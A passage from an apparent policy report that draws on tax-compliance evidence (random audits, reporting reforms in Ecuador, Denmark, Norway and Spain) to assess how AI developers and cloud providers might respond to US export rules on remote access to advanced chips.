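The United States has a much longer record of random audits. Between 1963 and 1988, the IRS thoroughly audited a random sample of individual returns about every three years, and its National Research Program does similar work today. These audits are the basis for the estimates that people misreport 1 percent of wage income and about 55 percent of income that third parties report little or not at all. The rate for income that third parties report but don't withhold tax from falls between the two. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS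 Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, notes that the 55 percent category includes some farm, rental and royalty income as well as sole proprietors' income.

The American 55 percent can't be compared directly with the Danish 37 or 15.8 percent to judge whether Americans cheat more, because the IRS adds an allowance for what its auditors missed, while the Danish figures include only what auditors found. The American classes are also cruder, since they follow the lines of the tax return and one line can mix visible and invisible income. The line for wages, for instance, includes tips that employers may not have reported. In both countries, though, compliance is much lower for invisible income than for visible income, and that is the finding an AI regulator can use.

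The American rates are also old. The *tax gap* is the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe and the tax they pay on time. In October 2024, the IRS projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, with taxpayers paying about 85 percent of what they owed voluntarily and on time. It had no audit results for that year, and instead applied compliance rates estimated mainly from audits of tax years 2014 to 2016 to the larger economy of 2022. The agency said that the projection reflected economic growth and changing sources of income, "not a change in taxpayer behavior." The projection can't show whether behaviour changed, because it assumes that people behaved as they did before.

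An update covering 2023 was due in the autumn of 2025. Johnson, who set up the IRS research programme that looks for better ways to identify underreported tax, recounts that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned the usefulness of the estimates and begun a review of how much of the gap is "addressable." Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, reported in September that the figures were still missing. They had not appeared by November 17, 2026, when EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* cited the economist Paul Krugman's complaint that their absence makes it harder to judge the effect of staff cuts at the agency. (The $606 billion is the 2022 gap after late payments and enforcement.)

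### What auditors miss

Audits find only income that leaves a trace, and income that nobody else reports leaves the fewest traces. The Danish evasion rates are therefore lower bounds, and the true gap in evasion between self-reported and third-party-reported income is probably larger than the measured gap.

For many years, the IRS dealt with this by multiplying the hidden income that auditors found without the help of third-party reports by 3.28. The factor came from a survey linked to audits in 1976, and Kleven and colleagues consider it so imprecise that the resulting totals are "at best rough approximations." The official estimate for 1992 was that individuals under-reported 13.2 percent of the income tax they owed. Without the multiplier, the figure would have been around 4 percent, not far above the 2.4 percent that the Danish auditors detected.

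The IRS now uses a statistical technique to try to account for differences in skill and experience between examiners. Roughly, if one examiner regularly finds more than others on similar returns, the difference suggests how much the others overlook. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment raises the estimated tax lost to individual under-reporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. Almost half of the higher estimate is money that no examiner has found. GAO criticised the IRS for not having studied why so much noncompliance escapes detection, and the IRS agreed to do so.

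Comparing examiners can't reveal income that even the best of them miss. The IRS accepts that this may happen with offshore accounts and with income that passes through partnerships and certain corporations to their owners, so its estimates of such income may be too low. These arrangements take money and advice to set up, so random audits may measure an ordinary tradesman's omissions fairly well but badly understate a wealthy investor's. A well-funded AI developer that wanted to conceal something would be more like the investor.

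False reports are another weakness of third-party reporting, and the Danish method of counting hides them. Suppose an employer and an employee agree to report a wage of 100 when the true wage is 130. If an auditor finds the extra 30, it counts as under-reporting of self-reported income, because it exceeds what the employer reported. If the auditor misses it, it isn't counted at all. The 0.3 percent stays the same either way. That figure measures how rarely people contradict existing third-party reports, so it can't show how often those reports are wrong. In AI oversight, even a very low rate of disagreement between customers and cloud providers would not show that the providers' reports were true.

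Finally, misreporting rates include honest mistakes as well as cheating. According to GAO, the tax gap includes errors from ignorance, confusion and carelessness, and the IRS lacks the data to separate them from deliberate evasion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates the deliberate part, including activity that people hide from the government altogether, at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. Even after decades of audits, the top of that range is more than two and a half times the bottom.

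### The missing sample of AI use

No authority has audited a random sample of AI use, so there is no rate to compare with the 0.3 and 37 percent, or the 1 and 55 percent. Inspecting an AI company could reveal what that company left out, but estimating a rate for AI use in general would require a sample of users.

To draw a random sample, an authority needs a list of the people it might audit. Denmark had one because every resident who is liable to income tax must file a return. An AI regulator could obtain a list of a cloud provider's customers or an API's accounts, but not of everyone who runs an open-weight model privately. Random audits would then cover only the AI activities that already have an outside reporter. They could produce an equivalent of the 0.3 percent for those activities, but not of the 37 percent for activities that no one else reports.

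Audits also depend on there being a true figure to find. A thorough examiner can often reconstruct income from bank statements and invoices. The amount of computation used in a training run can often be reconstructed too, if the logs survive. But whether a customer used a model for a dangerous purpose is a matter of judgement, and two competent auditors might disagree about the same records.

Random audits also have difficulty detecting rare harms. Suppose that one API account in 100,000 is used for serious misuse, and that a regulator audits 20,000 accounts at random, about as many as the number of people the Danish authority audited. Even if the auditors never miss a case in their sample, they have an 82 percent chance of finding none. A clean result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 in 100,000, or 1,500 serious misusers among ten million accounts. Random audits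 would work much better for common failings, such as customers who give a false business purpose or resellers who don't know who their customers are.

The results would also have to arrive quickly. The IRS did not publish its estimates for tax years 2014 to 2016 until 2022, because it takes years to select returns, audit them and check the data. Such figures remain useful because wages and cash payments change slowly. AI models change faster, so a regulator could have learned very little about the models of 2026 from a misreporting rate for those of 2020.

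## Reporting reforms: how taxpayers responded

Reforms can isolate the effect of a report better than random audits can. When a government starts collecting reports on income that only the taxpayer used to declare, the income becomes visible but is still the same kind of income. Researchers who studied such reforms usually found that taxpayers declared more of the newly visible income. Many taxpayers also changed something else, so their tax payments often rose by much less.

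### Offsetting in Ecuador

A company in Ecuador pays tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs. By 2011, the tax authority could estimate a company's revenue from the purchases other firms reported making from it, along with card payments, customs data and bank records. These estimates are usually too low because no third party reports most cash sales to consumers, so a company that declares even less has almost certainly underreported its revenue. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that 24 percent of company returns declared less revenue than third parties had reported.

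The authority had hardly used this information before. In 2011 and 2012, it e-mailed 7,993 notices to companies whose declared revenue fell short and asked them to correct their returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010. Because those years were already over, the companies could change what they reported but not what they had earned. For 2008, the authority told companies only that it had found additional revenue. For 2009 and 2010, it also gave them its figure.

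| Returns for | Notices | Figure given? | Firms that amended | Amending firms that matched the figure exactly | Revenue added per dollar of discrepancy, among firms that added any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,136 | No | 19% | 6% | 36 cents |
| 2009 | 2,221 | Yes | 11% | 39% | 92 cents |
| 2010 | 2,636 | Yes | 16% | 35% | 93 cents |

Most companies did nothing. Some never received the e-mail, and the others had little to fear. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a company for ignoring the e-mail only if it had also delivered a written notice by hand, which was too expensive to do thousands of times. Companies with large discrepancies were about as likely to ignore the e-mail as companies with small ones.

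The companies that raised their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for each added dollar of revenue. Suppose a company first declared revenue of 100 and costs of 80, and the authority had evidence of revenue of 200. A typical correction would put revenue at 200 and costs at 176, raising taxable profit from 20 to 24. If the company had corrected only its revenue, its taxable profit would have risen to 120.

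Some of the added costs were probably real. Carrillo and colleagues found that a number of companies had originally under-reported both their costs and their revenue. Under-reporting costs seems odd, because costs reduce tax. They attribute it to how the tax authority chooses whom to audit. A profit of 20 looks more plausible on revenue of 100 than on revenue of 1,000, so a company that wants to declare a small profit has a reason to under-report both. When a third-party report forces it to declare more revenue, it adds costs, true or false, until its profit is near the level it wanted to declare. It stops when a lower profit rate would attract too much attention.

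Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation. Before the notices, 28 percent of the companies had declared no revenue, and more than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000. When companies added costs, they most often changed the line for "Other Administrative Costs," which is hard for an outsider to check.

If every company with a notice about 2009 or 2010 had adopted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, tax would have risen by $193 million. The companies that amended their returns would have paid about $23 million of that. The notices for all three years together actually brought in about $2 million. By this arithmetic, Ecuador lost much more tax to companies that ignored the notices than to those that amended their returns but offset the increase with other changes, although offsetting removed most of the $23 million.

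In AI, offsetting would mean that developers' computation figures began to match their cloud providers' once a regulator compared the two, while less checkable parts of their disclosures changed in the opposite direction. For example, if a rule exempted some uses of computing, the share that developers assigned to those uses should rise once matching began. In the Ecuadorian rounds, companies that knew the authority's figure tended to copy it, even though it was only a minimum. This suggests that a regulator would learn more from a developer's figure if it asked for that figure before revealing the provider's.

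### Card payments in the United States

Offsetting also occurs where the tax authority is stronger. Since 2011, American card processors and payment platforms have sent the IRS a form showing how much each business received through them. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) examined the returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. About a million of the 23 million received the new form in its first year, but sole proprietors' total reported income did not jump.

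A change in a small group can be hard to see in such a large total. In theory, a business that had hidden receipts, and now knew which of them the IRS could see, would declare an amount close to the total on the form. About one recipient in ten declared an amount within 5 percent of it. Among businesses in this group that had filed before, the form raised declared receipts by up to 24 percent and declared expenses by up to 13 percent. For those that matched the form exactly, the estimates for 2011 alone are 20 percent for receipts and 17 percent for expenses. Net income hardly changed. As in Ecuador, the growth in expenses was in a residual line, this time "Other expenses."

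Slemrod and colleagues had no audit results, so they could not tell which expenses were false. A match between a business's reported receipts and its form also doesn't prove that the business is hiding cash. A business that sells only online may receive all its money through a payment platform and match the form honestly, and 42 percent of businesses whose forms came only from such platforms reported receipts within 5 percent of the total on their forms. But the most common businesses in the matching group were nail salons and beauty salons, which probably take a good deal of cash.

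The form also brought new businesses to the IRS's attention. Slemrod and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of the businesses whose reported receipts exactly matched the form filed a business return only because they received it. First-time filers who received the form were about four times as likely as other sole proprietors to declare expenses exactly equal to their receipts, so the extra returns may not have produced much tax, but the IRS now knew these businesses existed. A cloud provider's report could similarly alert a regulator to a developer it had never heard of, however much the developer offset the reported amount.

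An older American reform worked much better. When taxpayers had to give a Social Security number for every dependant they claimed, about 7 million claims disappeared, most of them fraudulent, according to earlier research that Slemrod and colleagues cite. The IRS could check each claim against a single fact. Business profit is harder to check because it depends on both receipts and expenses, and the card form covers only part of the receipts. By the same reasoning, an AI rule that depends on one checkable fact, such as whether a customer is a real company, should produce less offsetting than one that depends on how a developer classifies its work.

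### Relocation in Denmark

Danish crypto investors could also move their trading. On January 14, 2019, the Danish tax authority ordered the country's crypto exchanges, where people buy and sell cryptocurrencies, to hand over their customers' transactions since 2016. It could not compel exchanges abroad to do the same. *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies* (Boas and Barake 2024, revised August 2026) studies both what investors declared and where they traded.

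Before the order, more than 90 percent of people who sold crypto on Danish exchanges declared neither a gain nor a loss, although nearly every sale produces one or the other. To estimate the order's effect, Boas and Barake compared 9,903 investors who had used Danish exchanges with 8,088 who had used only foreign ones. By 2020, the first group's declared gains had risen relative to the second group's by 10.6 million kroner, or 104 percent of their 2017 level.

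Boas and Barake estimate that this increase equals 26.5 percent of the gains the group made in 2020. They couldn't observe those gains directly, so they inferred them from two assumptions. Without the order, declared gains would have fallen by 56 percent, as they did in the comparison group, and investors would have kept declaring 11.2 percent of their true gains, as in 2017. That implies true gains of 40 million kroner. On these assumptions, the order raised the declared share from about 11 percent to about 38 percent. Even if the 40 million is exactly right, the statistical margin of error means the increase could be from about 10 to 43 percent of true gains.

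Measuring the move abroad was harder because Boas and Barake couldn't see trades on foreign exchanges, so they used bank transfers to and from those exchanges as a sign of activity. They compared 835 investors who had used both Danish and foreign exchanges before the order with 8,733 who had used only foreign ones. After the order, the first group was 45.8 percent more likely to make such a transfer in a given quarter than the comparison group's behaviour would predict. Boas and Barake calculate this as an increase of 5.0 percentage points from a base of 11.1 percent. In an average quarter before the order, 15.3 percent of the first group had been active on Danish exchanges, so the increase in foreign activity equalled 32.7 percent of earlier domestic activity.

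That figure is probably an upper limit for Danish investors as a whole, because these 835 already had foreign accounts and could move easily. They accounted for 11.3 percent of trading on Danish exchanges, so if nobody else moved, the overall shift was 3.7 percent.

Even the upper limit may be too high. The 45.8 percent is relative to the last quarter before the order, when 63 of the 835 investors (7.5 percent) made a transfer, but the base of 11.1 percent is the average for the whole period before the order, which included a crypto boom. With the lower base, the increase is about 3.5 points and the upper limit about 23 percent. Foreign activity also fell in absolute terms as the boom faded. By the end of 2022, the number of investors making transfers had dropped from 63 to 37 in the first group and from 907 to 173 in the comparison group. The evidence for relocation is that the first group's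 activity fell much less. This is fairly convincing because the two groups had moved in parallel before the order and began to diverge immediately afterwards.

The increase in investors' foreign activity was statistically clear within two quarters, but the increase in declared gains was not clear until the 2020 tax year. Large investors also responded differently from small ones. By 2021, the tenth of investors with the largest sales left 55 percent of their sales undeclared, compared with around 90 percent for everyone else.

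Evasion could shift in this way long before crypto. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2008 study of customs reform in the Philippines by the economist Dean Yang, who found that enforcement against one method of avoiding duty prompted a shift to another.

Judging by the Danish results, if one country made its cloud providers report, some customers would soon move AI work to providers abroad or to their own hardware. Those who already had such an alternative would move first. The Danish percentages don't apply to AI, because an investor can easily move crypto between exchanges, whereas moving a large training run means finding thousands of suitable chips elsewhere.

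Danish investors who moved their crypto trading abroad could still be detected, because their money passed through Danish banks. Since November 2020, the tax authority has searched bank transfers for signs of foreign crypto trading and used the results to choose whom to audit. An AI regulator might likewise detect relocation from another point in the supply chain, such as chip sales.

Governments have also tried to extend reporting across borders, as they did earlier for offshore bank accounts. More than 75 countries have agreed to exchange reports on crypto customers from 2027. This should make foreign exchanges less attractive to people who want to hide gains, but it won't cover direct trades between users. In a 2021 survey by the Danish authority, such decentralised trades made up about 20 percent of transactions. The AI equivalent would be an agreement between the countries that host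 large cloud providers, but it would still leave out models running on private hardware.

### Reports without follow-up in Norway

A tax authority can also receive detailed reports and see little change in what taxpayers declare. Since 2019, the Norwegian authority has obtained complete trading records, with customers' names, from the country's crypto exchanges, and it publicises this every tax season. Yet *Crypto Tax Evasion* (Meling, Mogstad and Vestre, 2024) found that 80 percent of people who held crypto from those exchanges in 2021 failed to declare it, compared with 91 percent of people who had traded only elsewhere.

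Meling and colleagues calculated that, overall, 88 percent of Norwegians who held crypto didn't declare it. In a survey, 6.9 percent of Norwegians aged 15 or over said they held crypto, but only 0.8 percent declared any on their tax returns. About a quarter of the people approached answered the survey, and some may have concealed their holdings from the interviewers too, which would make the true rate higher. The 80 percent figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing the exchanges' records directly with the same people's tax returns.

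These rates are shares of people, however, and most of the people owed little. Those who declared nothing owed an average of about $200 for the year on their trades on Norwegian exchanges. The penalty was 20 percent of the evaded tax, or about $40. At that rate, the simple detection model implies that evasion pays on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 83 percent. The authority had the records to detect these people, but checking one taxpayer's documents by post cost it about $180.

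The tax return itself may have contributed. Like the Danish return, the Norwegian one arrives with wages and most other domestic income already filled in, so a taxpayer who wants to understate them has to change a figure that the tax authority supplied. Crypto holdings were not filled in, so a taxpayer could leave them out without making a false entry.

Denmark also had many small investors who declared nothing. More than 90 percent of people who sold crypto there still declared nothing in 2021, although the declared share of sales had risen, mainly because of large investors. Whether a reporting reform looks like a failure can therefore depend on whether researchers count the people who declare or the money declared.

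Reminder letters did work in Norway. In November 2020, the tax authority wrote to the 1,401 people who had declared crypto for 2018 but not for 2019, reminding them of the rules and mentioning that it had data on crypto transactions. About 45 percent of them declared crypto for 2020, compared with about 20 percent of a group of other investors who had also declared none the year before. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Meling and colleagues estimate that each letter brought in $122 of tax and cost $30. The authority didn't choose the recipients at random, though, and people who have declared crypto before are probably easier to persuade than people who never have.

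Norwegians have since declared much more crypto. Digital Watch's *Norway sees surge in cryptocurrency tax declarations* reports that they declared holdings of more than $4 billion for 2024, and that the tax director credits the authority's recent efforts. But declarations can also rise because ownership has risen, and Boas and Barake cite a 2026 version of the Norwegian study that found noncompliance remained high through 2024. Since January 2026, Norwegian exchanges have also had to report their customers' transactions under a new regime.

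Judging by the Norwegian evidence, if cloud or model providers sent reports that a regulator rarely followed up, most customers would carry on as before, even if they knew about the reports. This should be especially true of small customers, whose cases cost more to pursue than they seem to be worth. A regulator could pursue the few largest developers individually, but for everyone else it would need something as cheap as the Norwegian letter, such as an automatic query when a customer's usage doesn't match its stated purpose.

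### Staying below a threshold in Spain

Many reporting rules apply only above a certain size, which gives people and firms a reason to stay just below it. They can do this by *splitting* an activity into parts that each fall under the threshold, by doing less of it, or by reporting less of it.

Spain has a special tax unit that monitors companies with annual revenue above €6 million. It has more auditors per company than the rest of the tax authority, but companies above and below the threshold face the same tax rates. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) examined company accounts from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of companies just below €6 million. If companies had ignored the threshold, their number should have declined smoothly as revenue increased. The paper estimates from the size of the cluster that companies near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by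 €94,000 on average, and that those that moved below it to avoid the unit reduced theirs by €276,000 to €520,000, or roughly 5 to 9 percent.

A company can stay under the line by turning work away or by hiding revenue, and from their accounts, at least some companies appear to have hidden it. Relative to their revenue, companies just below the line reported more spending on materials and less on wages than companies just above it. Overstating materials reduces tax on profits, and understating wages reduces payroll tax. If companies had only turned work away, both kinds of spending should have been lower just below the line.

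Clustering was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Manufacturers sell to other businesses that keep records of the same transactions. Extra auditors can do more with good records, so these companies had more to gain from avoiding the auditors. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) also conclude in the journal version that monitoring and traceable records reinforce each other.

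Businesses don't always cluster below a reporting threshold. American payment platforms don't have to report on small sellers, yet Slemrod and colleagues found no sign that businesses kept their receipts just below the limits. A business can't easily control how its customers pay. Crossing the threshold is also a smaller change for it, since the IRS receives one more form, whereas a Spanish company that crosses its threshold comes under a specialist unit.

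AI thresholds are often amounts of computation, as with the US threshold for rented computing. The Spanish evidence suggests that developers would report training runs just below such a threshold, or split their work between several accounts or providers, if crossing it led to real scrutiny. They would have less reason to do this if crossing it only meant filing another form that nobody read. A regulator would find this behavior hard to measure, because very few developers train models near the highest thresholds. Spain had enough companies to distinguish a cluster from chance, but three training runs just below a threshold could easily be a coincidence.

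Some of those runs might also be smaller because the developer decided to train a smaller model. Whether that counts as avoidance depends on the rule's purpose. If computation is a good guide to danger, a smaller run means the rule has worked. If the developer can reach the same capability another way, for instance by using more computation at inference, the rule has only changed how the developer reaches it.

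### Repeal in the United States

Taxpayers can also respond through politics, even to a rule they can't easily avoid. The $600 threshold, which Congress undid in 2025, would have required payment platforms to send tax forms to millions of people who sold small amounts online. Such a rule is easy to attack because the burden on sellers and platforms is obvious, while the benefit to the treasury is uncertain, since sellers may offset the reported income elsewhere on their returns.

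In April 2025, Congress repealed another reporting requirement before any reporting had begun. Under a rule issued in late 2024, some companies that give users access to decentralised crypto trading would have had to report their customers' sales, starting with transactions in 2027. Opponents argued that these companies never hold customers' money and so couldn't collect the information. The procedure Congress used prevents the tax authority from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. Decentralised trading is the part of the crypto market where it is hardest to find anyone who could report sales, and the repeal removed some of the few candidates.

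These reversals suggest that AI reporting duties will meet the most resistance when they affect many small users or depend on companies whose role as reporters is disputed. A duty on a few large cloud providers would require far fewer forms and anger fewer users, but those providers have more money and better access to lawmakers than people who sell used goods online.

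## Chip sales and rented computing: rules and enforcement records

A company that wants to train a large AI model has to buy or rent thousands of specialised chips, and the supplier knows how many it provided. Computing power is therefore the part of AI that most resembles wages in tax enforcement. Heim and colleagues give the usual reasons for overseeing AI through computing power: there are few suppliers, big data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can turn customers away, and inspectors can count hardware. Data and algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them.

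The 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues was the first full account of cloud providers as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. It gives providers four roles: protecting models from theft, recording who used how much computing, verifying customers' identities and the general nature of their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Employers mostly just keep records and report them to the tax authority, which receives wage forms after the year is over. Airlines, which the paper also mentions, are a closer match because they check passengers' identities, keep a list of them and can refuse to let someone board, all before the flight leaves.

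Heim and colleagues see this as more precise than export controls on chips. A seller has little control over a chip after shipping it, whereas a provider can see how much a customer is using and stop the service. They also warn that several countries would have to take part, or AI work would move to places with weaker oversight. The United States has since tried, acting alone, to regulate foreign providers through the chips they buy.

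### From customer checks to export licences

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have put part of the scheme into law by making US cloud providers identify their foreign customers. It proposed the rule under Executive Order 14110, which the government later revoked. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to cover American customers with very large workloads as well, since a dangerous model could also come from inside the country. The customer checks in the American chip rules of 2026 rest on export-control law rather than on the order.

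A company that wants to export a controlled item must apply for a licence, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand information before granting one. In January 2026, BIS began to consider individual applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to give the government a list of remote users (those who will use the chips over the internet) if the users or their parent companies are in China or any of seven other jurisdictions. The buyer must also run know-your-customer checks.

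Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must confirm the chips' performance. Applicants themselves report who will use the chips, although BIS plans to check parts of what they certify. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under the January rule. Officials can read that many individually, whereas no tax authority could do the same with billions of forms.

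### Renting abroad before the November rule

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export. BIS took the same position in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore sell computing time to customers even if shipping the chips to them would have required a licence.

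CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company under US restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't get physical chips. This is the same kind of relocation seen among Danish crypto investors, except that the companies switched from buying chips to renting access to them and, on BIS's own reading, broke no rule.

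BIS closed a narrower gap first. Exporters had asked whether they could still sell chips without a licence to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On May 31, BIS answered that sellers needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was, but that "bona fide" operators of data centres could carry on until further notice (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). BIS didn't define the term.

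Nvidia had also begun to act before the government did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on November 9 that the company was imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. A black-market price is a rare direct measure of what evasion costs, and in the relocation model it is part of c, the cost of moving. The rise suggests that controls were making chips harder to get, but also that the chips were worth the higher price to some buyers.

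### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brings much of this rental business under the licensing system. For example, suppose a server maker wants to ship 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre in Japan. The data centre plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Dubai company whose parent is in Shenzhen.

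The server maker is the exporter, so it needs the licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a company with a covered parent. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter that never asks who the tenants are may therefore still need a licence.

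The licence requirement covers any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company in Dubai is therefore covered if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, even if several holding companies stand between them. Exporters and data centres are expected to check for direct and indirect ownership or control.

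"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator must add up the TPP it provides to such customers at one data centre or across "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The 1,000 chips in the example come to about 15.8 million TPP, so the server maker needs a licence. BIS decides each application on its merits.

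If the data centre signs the Dubai company only after the chips have arrived, the duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, even if they took no part in the original sale. The rule also has no minimum share of American content, so a manufacturer can't escape it by building a covered chip into a foreign server.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see on shopping sites and social media. It reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. Data centres that already served covered customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions."

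The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are, because BIS sees a higher risk there that somebody will pass the chips on. Exporters don't need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, monthly reports to the government are enough, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

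### What the government learns

The rule makes companies find out a great deal more than they have to tell the government.

| Fact | Who has to establish it | When the government is told |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a data-centre customer has a covered parent | Chip exporter and data centre | Only if someone applies for a licence |
| How much computing such customers get | Data centre | Only if someone applies for a licence |
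| Advanced chips going to US-headquartered companies in the five countries | Exporter | Monthly |
| Advanced chips going to other companies in the five countries | Exporter | Before shipment, in a licence application |
| Remote users with Chinese or similar links, for H200-class chips sold to China | Licence applicant | Before shipment, in a licence application |
| Computing rented to covered customers below the threshold | Data centre, to know that it needs no licence | No routine report |

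The monthly reports are the closest equivalent to a wage form, because the exporter tells the government about somebody else. They cover only American companies in five countries, probably the buyers that worry BIS least. Shipments to other buyers in those countries need a licence, so the government learns of each one in advance from the application. In a country where chips don't otherwise need a licence, such as Japan in the example, the government isn't told about a shipment unless the exporter or the data centre concludes that a customer is covered.

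An employer has to file a tax form for every employee, and if it leaves one out, the employee's own return may reveal the omission. A data centre, however, applies for a licence only if it decides it needs one, and its customer files nothing with BIS. When no application arrives, BIS can't tell from its files whether the data centre had no covered customers, missed one, or knew of one and didn't apply. It could tell if large data centres had to submit a yearly list of their biggest customers and those customers' parent companies, because officials could then check the list against company registers.

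The two facts in the licence test also differ in reliability. A provider has a commercial reason to measure the computing it sells, but not to trace who ultimately owns a customer, and it may even lose the customer by finding out. The broad definition of knowledge is meant to counter this, but officials still have to prove that a company avoided learning who the owner was.

US export rules require companies to keep records for five years, so investigators who suspect a data centre should be able to reconstruct what it bought and what checks it made, at least if it cooperates or has something to lose in the United States. These records help once investigators have a suspect, but they don't identify suspects the way matching third-party reports against tax returns does.

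The exemption for recommender systems depends on a third fact, the purpose of the work, which is even harder to check because a company can use the same chips to recommend videos or to run a language model. If covered customers respond by offsetting, as companies in Ecuador did, the share of rented computing that they describe as recommendation should rise around the February deadline. BIS could test this only if it also collected figures on exempt use.

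### The threshold in chips and operations

To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

For a chip at the upper limit of the January rule, 21,000 TPP, the number would be about 570.

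Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent utilisation, a common working assumption, 760 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform

760 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is a little under a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The same chips would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and between ten and eleven years to reach 10²⁶. The chip threshold is low compared with data centres that hold tens of thousands of chips, and a company training one of the largest models at a single foreign site would exceed it many times over.

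But TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, not how much it has computed. A customer just under the limit can keep computing indefinitely, so the rule slows a large training run without capping its size. Using lower-precision numbers also allows faster computing under the same limit. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because each number is half as long. A developer that can train in 8-bit could get up to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the same chips in 90 days.

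### Splitting work between sites and providers

Spanish companies kept their reported revenue just below the level at which a specialist tax unit would monitor them. The computing threshold creates a similar incentive to stay below it, which the definition of linked data centres partly addresses. Heim and colleagues note that training a large model currently requires chips in the same place, because the chips constantly exchange results. If an operator connected several sites well enough to train one model, the sites would probably count as linked because they would share a workload.

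Other work is much easier to split up. Separate copies of a model can answer users' questions from different places, and smaller experiments can also run separately. Suppose a company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. Each provider supplies about 11 million TPP and doesn't need a licence to supply that amount. Together, the 3,500 chips could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The company probably couldn't train one very large model this way, but it could do a great deal of inference. Ansari's comparison of training and inference suggests that extra inference can make up for some missing training.

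If one provider owns all the sites, its billing records will show the total, though the rule may not require it to count unconnected sites together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the government would count them together, and whether to separate computing for covered customers from the rest. An operator that follows this advice for sound legal reasons may look to outsiders much like one that is helping a customer stay under the limit.

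If a customer rents computing at sites owned by different providers, only the customer knows the total, because each provider sees just its own share. Chip sellers know how many chips each provider bought but not who rents them. A tax authority can add up a person's income from several payers because each payer's form includes the same taxpayer identification number. Computing rentals below the reporting threshold produce no form, and cloud customers have no common identification number across providers.

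This also makes splitting hard to study. Researchers could find the cluster of Spanish companies just below €6 million because companies above and below that threshold filed accounts. BIS will receive applications only from those above 12 million TPP, so even a large cluster just below that level would not appear in the bureau's records.

### Estimates of diverted chips

*Diversion* means passing chips on to a buyer or country that the exporter could not lawfully have supplied. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling uses 1.5 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts is about a million chips, some 1,300 times as many as the rental threshold allows at one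 data centre.

Their basic method is to match records for whole countries. They compare the chips that leave factories with the chips that data centres outside China report installing, and find that many are missing. They also compare trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

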